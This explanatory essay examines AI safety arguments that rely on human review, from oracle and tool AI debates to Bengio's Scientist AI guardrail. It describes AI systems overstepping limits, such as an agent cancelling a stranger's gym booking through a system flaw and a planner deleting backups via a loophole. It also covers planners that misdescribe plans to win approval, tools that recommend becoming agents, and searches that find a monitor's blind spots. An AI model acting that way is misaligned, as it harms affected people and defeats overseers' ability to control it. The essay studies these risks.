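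The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers in a case that drivers brought against Uber. Uber had closed the drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and said that employees had checked the cases. In April 2023 the court found that Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Because Uber had to show that its reviewers had done real work, the court did not have to establish that the drivers were innocent or that the software was wrong. Later that year a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to give drivers the information that the appeal ruling required.

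## Safety arguments that rely on a human reader

Insurance and privacy laws rely on a reviewer to protect one patient or borrower at a time. Writers on AI safety have hoped that a human reader could also prevent an AI far more capable than its users from doing serious harm. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried that such a system would have great power to steer the future toward goals that might be flawed. Solving that problem in general had proved harder than expected, so they examined a narrower approach, an AI that only answers questions. Bostrom returned to the idea in a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014).

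### Why an answer might be safer than an action

The case for an AI that only answers has four supports:

- The system has no goals about what happens in the world, so it has no reason to mislead anyone.
- It has no means of acting, so a plan stays on the screen until someone carries it out.
- A competent person reads each answer and can refuse to follow it.
- Answers arrive slowly enough for that person to read them.

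The safety of Karnofsky's tool AI depends mainly on its having no goals, whereas Bostrom's oracle may be an agent with its own goals, so its safety depends more on confinement. *From Superinelligence*, a set of reading notes on the book, lists two kinds of precaution that apply fully to an oracle: boxing, which limits the ways the system can affect the world, and domesticity, which means giving it only modest aims.

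A genie, an AI that carries out commands, is harder to confine than an oracle, which only answers questions, because a genie has to act on the world. According to *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom suggested that anyone planning to confine a genie tightly might do better to give it less access and ask it for blueprints. A person then has to build the design and can look for faults before starting. If software instead builds whatever the blueprint describes, no person has to make that check, and the system is in effect a genie again.

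| Support | When a person executes the plan | When software executes it automatically |
|---|---|---|
| No goals about outcomes | Depends on how the builders made the system | Still depends on that |
| No means of acting | Present | Gone |
| A reader who can refuse | Present if the reader is competent and pays attention | Gone |
| Time to read | Present if there are few enough plans | Usually gone |

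Once a planning tool carries out its own plans, people usually lose the time to read them, because the tool no longer has to work at a person's pace. Google's cooling software made a decision every five minutes, and Yudkowsky pointed out that a computer does not ask permission each time it reallocates its memory. A system that carried out one plan a week would still leave people time to read it, but that would help only if someone could still reject the plan.

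Bostrom also considered a genie or sovereign that describes what it will do before doing it, much as Claude Code can present a plan before starting work. This preview restores a human reader, who can review the plan before the system acts. However, *Superintelligence 15* notes that a preview of a large and complicated future must leave out almost everything. The system can point out a side effect only if it has some idea that the person might object to it. If it is wrong about what people value and has no sign of the error, the preview will probably omit what they would have refused.

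### Whether an answering system has goals

A system's goals, or lack of them, do not change when software starts executing its plans. People disagree about whether a capable question-answering system can lack goals. Before his exchange with Karnofsky, Yudkowsky argued that it cannot, because it has to choose which information to gather and which of countless possible answers to return. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, he measured the power of this selection by how small a target it can hit in a large space of possibilities. He considered any system with enough of this power dangerous to be near. He thought people overlook the goal in answering because a simple answer, such as telling someone the time, takes so little effort.

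A system can search powerfully for an answer without aiming to change the world. Commenters under *Tools versus agents* discussed an AI that advises on building a sturdy bridge. It might select the design that would be sturdiest if built, or it might select the advice most likely to result in a sturdy bridge, taking into account how its readers will react.

Suppose a planning tool for delivery vans has two plans, and the dispatcher would probably refuse one because it looks strange.

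| What the planner displays | Hours saved if executed | Chance that the dispatcher accepts | Expected hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, described accurately | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Plan B, described accurately | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| Plan A, described misleadingly | 100 | 70% | 70 |

A planner that scores plans by what they would achieve if executed displays plan A with an accurate description, and the dispatcher probably refuses it. A planner that scores plans by the effect of displaying them scores highest by misdescribing plan A, even if its builders never intended any deception. Karnofsky was thinking of the first kind of planner. Developers train many language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which is a step towards the second kind.

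If software executes whatever the planner selects, plan A saves 100 hours however the planner describes it, so the planner gains nothing from a misleading description. But automatic execution also removes the protection that a human reader gave. The incentive to mislead returns if a second AI checks the plans and the planner's explanations can sway it, which is why Anthropic's classifier does not receive those explanations.

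The need for human cooperation also affects which plans score well. Armstrong imagined a plan to kill one named person after another. An agent could carry it out, but people following it by hand would become suspicious after the first few deaths and stop. A planner that predicted this would score the plan low, and automatic execution removes that penalty. Armstrong did not find the penalty reassuring, since it also favours plans that people would not want to stop until it was too late.

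Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that giving a very capable AI an explicitly agent-like structure can make it more predictable and transparent, so he doubted that leaving out goals is always safer. One reason might be that people can examine written goals, whereas a powerful search with no stated goal may find solutions that nobody anticipated. Scientist AI, a proposed system that only predicts, takes the opposite approach.

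### A plan to cut the storage bill

A planner can do harm without goals of its own. Suppose a company pays $10,000 a month to store data and asks its planner to cut the bill by 40% without interrupting its website. The planner ranks plans by how much money they save.

| Plan | Monthly saving | Effect on the website |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all the backups | $4,500 | None |
| Delete duplicates, move old files to cheaper storage and keep backups for three months instead of a year | $4,100 | None |
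| Delete duplicates only | $1,200 | None |

The first two plans meet the target, and deleting the backups ranks first because it saves more. This is a loophole, a way of meeting the stated goal that defeats its purpose. The company wanted to pay less to keep its data safe, but the request didn't say that the data had to stay safe.

An IT manager who reads "delete all the backups" will refuse within seconds, because the manager knows what backups are for. Software that executes the top plan deletes them. Next month's bill is $5,500, the website runs normally, and the plan looks successful by every measure the planner uses. The company discovers the mistake when a disk fails or an attacker locks its files, perhaps a year later, and then has no backups to restore from.

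A fixed rule against deleting backups would block a plan to delete them, but perhaps not a plan to keep each backup for only one hour, which is nearly as harmful. A hurried manager might also approve the deletion if the planner described it as "remove redundant copies of data".

The example has one plan and one reader. If the company used planners for all its computer systems and they produced 500 plans a day, one in 1,000 of them harmful, there would be one harmful plan every two days on average.

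| Review | Harmful plans executed per day | Average time between them | Harmful plans per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2 days | 183 |
| Catches 15% | 0.425 | 2.4 days | 155 |
| Catches 90% | 0.05 | 20 days | 18 |

The 15% rate is close to the 13.6% of testers who refused a dangerous command in Anthropic's test. A company whose reviewers do no better would pay for review and still suffer nearly all of the harm. Reaching 90% would probably take far more time per plan. One full-time reviewer would have less than a minute for each plan, and spending five minutes on each would take almost 42 hours a day, the work of more than five people.

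Even 18 harmful plans a year is too many if each could be as serious as losing the backups. Suppose the company will accept only one harmful plan in ten years, during which its planners will produce about 1.8 million plans. Without review, no more than about one plan in 1.8 million can be harmful. The limit is about one in 1.5 million if a reader catches 15% of harmful plans, and one in 180,000 if the reader catches 90%. For the same amount of harm, a reader with catch rate c allows the planner to produce harmful plans 1/(1 − c) times as often, which is ten times as often at 90% but less than 1.2 times as often at 15%.

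This calculation treats harmful plans as mistakes a careful reader has a fair chance of noticing. If the harm is in a step that nobody understands, the catch rate for that plan is close to zero, however long people spend reading it.

### Plans that readers cannot judge

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky imagined an oracle that recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that it will produce a protein that cures cancer. People could not work out whether the protein would fold as predicted, so the oracle's explanation would be of little use.

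Yudkowsky also examined the short program Karnofsky had written to sketch his tool. Nobody had explained how four of its parts would work: understanding what the user wants, predicting the consequences of actions, choosing a plan without trying every possible one, and explaining the choice. Karnofsky's sketch simply looped through all possible actions. Yudkowsky wrote that even Google Maps doesn't do that, and that standard methods for finding routes quickly may guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best one.

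Search methods need bigger shortcuts on harder problems. Yudkowsky noted that computer scientists took 15 years to prove that some positions of the Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A general planner's answer would therefore depend on which solutions its method could easily generate, as well as on the user's request. The user would see a good plan without knowing which better or safer plans the search had skipped.

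After taking a dozen answers on faith, a user might ask for plans that people can understand. Yudkowsky thought this would cause new problems, because the program would then need a way to score its explanations:

- If it scores how accurate the user's beliefs become, it may favour predictions that come true because someone reads them. Yudkowsky took an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and dies by suicide, which ends the disease at no cost.
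- If it scores only how good the final outcome is, it may say something false that leads the user to bring that outcome about.
- If it scores how happy the user is, it may try to persuade the user to take drugs.

Being able to refuse a recommendation does not protect the patient, because reading the answer is itself harmful. Yudkowsky argued that "Just make suggestions—don't do anything!" is an instruction in English, and that programmers would still have all the difficult work to do.

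Karnofsky answered that ordinary software had repeatedly overcome the gap between how programs and people think. Google Maps, he said, does not think as he does, but it displays what he needs to know. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain, and that the winning program in a Netflix competition to predict film ratings blended 107 algorithms, which would make it much harder to explain. Both can be right, since a traveller can check a route against a map and the roads but has no similar way to check a new theory of protein folding.

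Besides reading a plan, people can sometimes test it on a small scale. A laboratory could make Yudkowsky's protein and try it on cells before giving it to anyone. This works for drugs but not for a single plan that would change a whole economy.

If people cannot judge a very capable planner's recommendations, then approving them is little different from executing them automatically, and connecting the planner to the world would remove little protection. This means the planner's advice is more dangerous than it looked, which is no reason to connect it. Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought about what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but had not made much progress in stating it precisely.

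### When the best plan is to become an agent

In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong argued that a tool AI might recommend being turned into an agent. He supposed that someone asks the AI for the best plan to reach a goal using the resources they control, such as money, energy and influence. The AI is one of those resources, and an unusually effective one. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to have the AI pursue it as an agent, and this plan gets better as the AI becomes more capable.

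A delivery company might ask its planner how to reduce late deliveries. The planner calculates that vans lose the most time while drivers wait for the dispatcher to approve new routes, and it recommends sending routes straight to the vans. Gwern expected managers to reach this conclusion themselves because of the cost of review, so the company may not notice that the recommendation would give the planner more control.

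Armstrong suggested that the recommendation could also be less obvious. A complicated plan might turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, copy its software into an agent, or make it an agent indirectly by leading people to consult it often and always follow its advice. In his earlier post, he argued that this tendency arises because plans that rely on the AI score higher, even if the program itself has no aims. The "want" in the later title can also be read as a tendency of the plans rather than an aim of the program.

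One of several objections from commenters was that a tool does nothing by default, so a tool told to carry out a finite task and stop would not create an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop does not rule out a plan that turns the tool into an agent. The program can stop as instructed, and the person who follows its plan can then build the agent.

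The same commenter saw no problem to solve, because Google Maps does not send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. The comparison holds for planners that can choose only from a fixed set of actions. A route planner chooses among roads, and no combination of roads gives it control of a car. A language model can write any plan that can be put into words, including one that asks for a password or wider permissions. Whether Armstrong's argument applies to a particular planner therefore depends largely on what it can propose.

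Another commenter compared the worry to refusing to build a bridge because bridges collapse in earthquakes, even though engineers can design one to withstand all but the rarest earthquakes. Someone replied that rejecting each unsafe design as it comes up is not enough, because whoever builds an AI has to settle on one design, and its safety depends on the details. Armstrong accepted that his argument might not apply far beyond simple cases. He was confident he could construct a toy example in which a tool's top plan was to become an agent, but said finding out how far it applied to real systems would be a much longer project.

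The planner also has no obvious reason to hide such a plan. If it scores plans by what they would achieve when executed, "connect me to the vans" can appear at the top of the list, and the dispatcher can refuse it. The danger Armstrong described is greatest when the planner scores the effect of its display or when the conversion is buried in a long plan. Once software executes the plans, the danger no longer requires either condition. A storage planner that can already change permissions could give itself access to the billing system as one step in an ordinary plan, without having to persuade anyone.

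### Where advice is still safer

These arguments are weakest for planners whose answers people can check easily. Bostrom argues that even an untrustworthy oracle can be worth consulting, because some answers are hard to find but easy to verify. For example, someone looking for two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 might divide it by each prime number in turn and succeed at the 23rd, which is 83. Someone given the answer 83 × 97 can check it with one multiplication, whether or not the source was honest.

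A program can do that multiplication too, so automatic execution need not remove this protection. The protection depends on the check covering everything the user cares about. Anyone can confirm that 20 moves solve a Rubik's Cube by making them, but showing that no shorter solution exists takes far more work. In the storage example, software can easily verify that a plan saves at least 40%. It cannot verify that the company keeps everything it needs unless someone has listed those things, whereas the manager could recognise a missing item without having listed it.

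Making actions reversible also reduces the need for a reader, provided that somebody notices the mistake in time. The company could hold deleted files for 30 days before erasing them. That would protect the website's files, because staff would soon complain if pages disappeared. But nobody uses backups from day to day, so deleted backups could be erased before anyone noticed. A weekly test that restores a few files from backup would reveal the loss while the company could still reverse it.

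Another protection is to ask the system only narrow questions. Bostrom's example is the pocket calculator, an oracle that already far outperforms people at one task without raising concerns about its plans. A commenter on *Tools versus agents* proposed a more powerful version that would receive only axioms and a statement to prove, and would reset after each problem. It could not accumulate knowledge of the outside world, so it would have little basis for influencing events there. Another commenter replied that mathematics alone would not change the world, and that the system would become more useful and more dangerous as people gave it knowledge of physics, the Earth and human beings. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Oracle* likewise suggests that a system that reports whether a theorem has a proof may be safe, but offers no way to use it to solve larger problems.

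A user can also restrict the form of the answers, for example to yes or no. This leaves no room for a persuasive argument, although ten such answers are enough to pick out one plan from 1,024. The restriction does little to protect against a foolish or malicious user, which Bostrom regarded as a risk even with an oracle that works as intended. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on a lower storage bill might knowingly approve deleting the backups.

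A short answer can also have large effects if other people or software act on it. SCHUFA's credit score was a single number, but a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse credit. If a bank's software makes a loan whenever an oracle answers yes, one wrong yes can lose the bank the full amount, and the applicant may have spent the money before anyone reads the answer.

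## Scientist AI, a proposal for a system that only predicts

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom looked for ways to confine an oracle because it might have aims of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, wants to train a system that never develops such aims. He calls it Scientist AI, and in June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it.

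Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, described a system that would explain the world without acting in it. They expected people to use it to speed up research, check the actions of AI agents and help build more capable AI safely. Companies were more interested in agents. Bengio told the World Economic Forum in 2025 that agents were where companies could make "the fast buck" (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*). He called the pressure to automate work and reduce costs "irresistible".

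### Keeping claims apart from facts

Bengio blames two stages of current training for giving AI systems goals that nobody chose. A model first learns to imitate human writing, and perhaps human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward it for answers that people like, which can also reward flattery or deception.

Scientist AI would instead learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Developers could train it on much of the same text as current models, but they would label the text differently. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts. Everything else would be labelled a "communication act", a record that somebody said something at a certain time. If the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is accelerating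 upwards, the record that it said so is true, but the predictor still has to estimate how likely the claim itself is to be true.

Suppose the predictor puts the chance that a pump is safe at 80%, and the manufacturer then says it is safe. If manufacturers say this about safe pumps 99% of the time and about unsafe ones 90% of the time, the claim raises the probability only to about 81%. An independent laboratory then passes the pump. If the laboratory passes 95% of safe pumps and 5% of unsafe ones, the probability rises to about 99%. These invented numbers show how the predictor could learn from a biased source without repeating its claims.

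Because few records would count as facts, the predictor might learn that "is true" means little more than "people say so". To prevent this, the design requires the system to consider a claim's truth as one possible reason somebody made it. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to favor factual explanations because one fact can explain many people's claims, but they treat this as an assumption that still needs testing. The assumption is more plausible for claims about a pump, whose faults also show up in measurements and accident reports, than for claims where the only evidence is what people say.

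### No credit for changing the world

Training could still make an accurate predictor harmful if it rewarded the effects of the predictor's answers. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing this month, and a newspaper publishes the predictor's forecast. A forecast of 2% would not change the bank's chance of failing, but a forecast of 99% would make customers withdraw their money and raise that chance to 99%, so either forecast would be accurate.

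Both forecasts are correct once published, but the second scores better. Its average squared error is 0.0099, compared with 0.0196 for the first, because near-certain events are easier to forecast. A developer who trained the predictor on how its published forecasts turned out would therefore reward it for causing the failure.

Consequence invariance is a training rule meant to keep a predictor from choosing answers for their effects. Training uses a fixed set of past records and must not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers cause. The predictor can still forecast the effects of an action, including the effects of publishing its own answer.

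Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version, which swaps the labels of futures that were equally likely before anyone looked at the evidence. A consequence-invariant training process treats a predictor and its swapped version alike. In one of their examples, forecasts influence a counter that starts at zero and moves left or right. A predictor unaffected by swapping left and right cannot steer the counter to +5 from both sides, because its swapped version would steer to −5. But it could still steer the counter back to zero, which the swap leaves unchanged. The protection therefore depends on which outcomes the swap changes, and Bengio and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to test from outside.

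In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested another safeguard, predicting what would happen in an imagined world where the AI did not exist or had no effect. But people want forecasts so that they can act on them. Suppose a road has a 90% chance of a traffic jam if nobody publishes a forecast, and every ten points in a published forecast lower that chance by six points because some drivers stay away. If the predictor published its 90%, the real chance would be 36%.

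The 2026 design looks for a forecast that is still right after publication, which for this road is about 56%. For the bank there are two such forecasts, 2% and 99%. The "scaffold", the program code around the predictor, chooses between them using written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the answer that makes harm less likely. This largely answers the objection, but it means that the scaffold is already choosing between futures.

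### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Training could still produce a predictor that hides dangers, even if only by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of a specified harm by a set amount. They call a predictor dangerous if, even with this guardrail, its answers together raise the odds of that harm past a second limit. Such a predictor has to underestimate the danger of its own answers.

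Their main result concerns the chance that training produces one. They sort all possible predictors into bands with roughly equal training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. At every step of training:

```
chance that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R
```

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. The short proof adds up the dangerous predictors band by band. Showing that R and C are small is harder.

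Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small using the example of a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To do severe harm, the chatbot might have to influence 100 users gradually, with 100 risky replies to each, and the predictor would have to wrongly approve all 10,000. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000. The researchers expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident.

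The paper acknowledges that the chatbot figure is only an illustration, and the figure is probably too favourable. Errors in a trained model often have a common cause. If the predictor wrongly rates flattery as harmless, it will make that mistake with every user, and the chance of 10,000 errors could be close to the chance of one. The paper's appendix allows for something like this, noting that the bound weakens if dangerous errors barely affect the training error. Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Researchers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small.

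Even when the predictions are as good as the evidence allows, the argument also depends on the guardrail working over a long series of answers. If the guardrail lets each answer raise the odds of a disaster by up to 1%, and the increases compound, 1,000 answers could multiply the odds by more than 20,000, turning a one-in-a-million risk into about 2%. Google's cooling system made that many decisions in three and a half days. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting a risk budget for the whole series, but leave the details to future work.

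Their guarantee does not cover several other sources of harm:

- people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor;
- isolated honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power;
- training records that somebody selected in order to cause harm;
- questions written to trick the predictor;
- several predictors affecting one another;
- agents that developers build on top of the predictor.

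Misuse and agents matter most for commercial use, because customers choose the purpose and most of them want the software to act.

### A check that acts without a reader

LawZero's first planned use for its predictor would let companies keep their agents. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the predictor would examine other AI systems' actions and block those likely to cause harm. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero hopes to work with companies such as the Canadian AI developer Cohere.

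Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The code around it then compares these estimates with limits set in advance:

```
if the predicted harm is below the lower limit:
    install the patch
else if it is below the upper limit:
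    ask for more checks or a person's approval
else:
    withhold the patch and use a safe fallback
```

Most of the predictor's answers would take effect without anyone reading them. Of the four arguments for an AI that only answers, the main one left is that the AI has no goals. The predictor can only allow or block what another system proposes, which limits the harm it can start. The formal argument assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but blocking is not always safe. If the predictor blocks a security patch, for example, attackers can exploit the flaw until somebody installs the patch.

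Scientist AI might be harder to mislead than the classifiers that replaced approval prompts. It could read the agent's explanations, which Anthropic withholds from its classifier, because it would record "the agent said this deletion is safe" as a claim and judge separately whether the deletion is safe. Bengio and colleagues think this should also give some protection against instructions hidden in web pages, but they have not tested it.

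Companies would then be under commercial pressure to raise the limits. Suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 actions a day and a low limit sends 5% of them to people for review. If the company raises the limit so that only 0.5% need review, the reviews take a tenth of the time. The predictor's estimates are the same in both cases, but the company has accepted more risk to save staff time.

### From predictor to agent

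In an April 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked Bengio whether Scientist AI had to be non-agentic. Bengio accepted that "what the world is demanding and building are these agents that have goals". He said he could have explained his aims better, having focused heavily on the non-agentic predictor. A year earlier, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) had presented non-agentic AI as a possible route to safe agents.

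His method is to ask the predictor about actions, for example how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. A short program can do the rest:

```
for each possible action:
    ask the predictor how likely the action is
    to achieve the user's goal and the safety goal
execute the action with the highest probability
```

Lu and Bengio describe the kind of incident that the safety goal has to prevent. An Australian man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The man had not asked for this and told the agent to reverse it, but the agent could not restore the reservation.

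Suppose the program above had the same task, with these invented probabilities:

| Action | He gets into the class | He gets in and nobody loses a place unwillingly |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 20% | 20% |
| Ask the gym to add a place | 35% | 35% |
| Cancel the three reservations ahead of him | 95% | 0% |

Given only the user's goal, the program cancels the reservations. The predictor is correct that cancelling them would probably get him in. The goal-seeking comes from the program, which supplies a goal, compares actions by how well they serve it and carries out the best one. This is the loop Tallinn described to Karnofsky, with a more carefully trained predictor. An overview by LawZero lists goal-directedness and affordances (means of acting) among the pillars of agency, and the program provides both.

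The safety goal corrects the choice only if it covers the harm in question. A rule against injuring anyone would leave the cancellations at the top of the list. Scientist AI has an advantage over a fixed rule because its designers can describe harm in ordinary language, and the predictor should allow for the more dangerous reading where the wording is ambiguous. But Bengio and colleagues write that specifying harm well enough to withstand optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", the problem of making AI do what people intend. They say their own argument does not need a perfect definition. An agent that searches for the best way to reach its goal is much more likely to exploit flaws in that definition than a predictor that answers questions.

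The program's choice also depends on how it combines the two goals. Suppose one way of installing a patch has a 95% chance of working and a 10% chance of interrupting a hospital's systems, while another has a 60% chance of working and a 0.1% chance of interruption. If these chances are independent, the first method works without an interruption about 86% of the time and the second about 60%. A program that maximises this combined probability picks the first method, but a program with a separate limit on harm, like the guardrail, can reject it.

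LawZero answers that people can see where the agency is. In today's models, training may create goals that nobody wrote down, whereas a program around Scientist AI would have its goal and limits written in code that an auditor could read. Bengio and colleagues agree that the whole system may be an agent even if the predictor is not. Making agency visible is an improvement, but it does not mean that the predictor's guarantees apply to the agent.

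| What the design offers for the predictor | Inside an agent that executes the top-scoring action |
|---|---|
| Training does not reward the effects of answers | Still true if nobody trains the predictor on the agent's results |
| The predictor has no goals of its own | May still be true, but the program has a goal |
| Training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor | The proof covers the predictor behind its guardrail, not the agent |
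| Overconfident answers are rare in ordinary use | Weaker, because a search can seek out the exceptions |

The problem in the last row matters in practice even if the predictor is very accurate. Suppose the predictor wrongly rates one harmful plan in 1,000 as safe. If a person proposes one harmful plan, it has a 0.1% chance of passing. If a program searches through 10,000 harmful plans, about ten will pass, and the program will execute one of them if it scores higher than the safe plans. According to the July paper, confident errors become rare over the questions people are likely to ask, but some may remain.

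Bengio's plan also uses the same model to choose actions and to check them. The summary that accompanies the interview says this avoids the risk that an agent might learn to fool a separately trained guardrail. That is a reasonable argument about deliberate deception, but using the same model does not help with unintentional mistakes, which the model would probably repeat when it checked its own plan.

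Bengio told Wiblin that training the predictor in a modified way could give an agent "the same kind of guarantees", but the July paper leaves safety arguments for such agents to future work. It also warns that its safety argument would no longer apply if the predictor were trained on the results of its own actions. Developers would have a strong reason to do this, because such training, called reinforcement learning, is a standard way to make agents better at their tasks.

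The design does allow some learning from results. If a patch interrupted a service, developers could add this to the records for the next training run to improve the predictor's forecasts. But they could not keep whichever version of the predictor earned the most money or pleased the most customers, because that would select it for its effects. A firm selling Scientist AI would therefore have to give up a common way of improving products to keep the guarantee.

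### Cost, timing and missing experiments

LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors by the time of the interview and hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support. A model as large as those of the leading companies would cost billions. If LawZero can afford only a much less capable predictor, an advanced agent could disguise the purpose of its actions from it. Using one model as both agent and check would avoid this difference in capability, but a company or government would have to pay for the full-sized version.

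Wiblin doubted Bengio's claim that Scientist AI might be more capable than its rivals, because companies would presumably be investing in it if that were true. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. Both explanations are plausible, but the mathematics has been public since July, so continued lack of interest from companies would now be somewhat stronger evidence against the claim. Still, a paper without experiments is unlikely to persuade a company to change how it trains its models.

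Critics also argue that AI is advancing too fast for Scientist AI to arrive in time. Bengio told Wiblin that the next year or two would need a lot of engineering. He argues that even a 1% chance of everyone dying justifies trying several approaches, though he does not claim that LawZero will certainly be early enough. This is a good reason to fund the research, but it does not settle whether a company should wait for the result. Scientist AI also could not stop a competitor from releasing an agent without it, so Bengio calls for international agreements as well.

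The July paper proposes experiments but reports none. For example, researchers could check whether the predictor answers consistently when they reword or translate a question, and whether it distinguishes a claim from the fact that somebody made it. Bengio and colleagues assume, but have not yet shown, that a system trained this way would keep the abilities of ordinary language models.

LawZero plans two kinds of test. It would train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also retrain existing models that their developers have published for others to modify. Retraining is quicker and could show whether a model becomes more honest without losing ability, but the mathematical guarantees would not apply because the original training may already have introduced hidden goals.

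No results from either kind of test appear to have been published by early October 2026. LawZero has published experiments on whether language models can detect disturbances that researchers introduce into their internal calculations. Developers sometimes use such disturbances in training, so a model that detected them might also detect when it was being trained. This work is relevant to whether tests of current models can be trusted, but it does not test Scientist AI.
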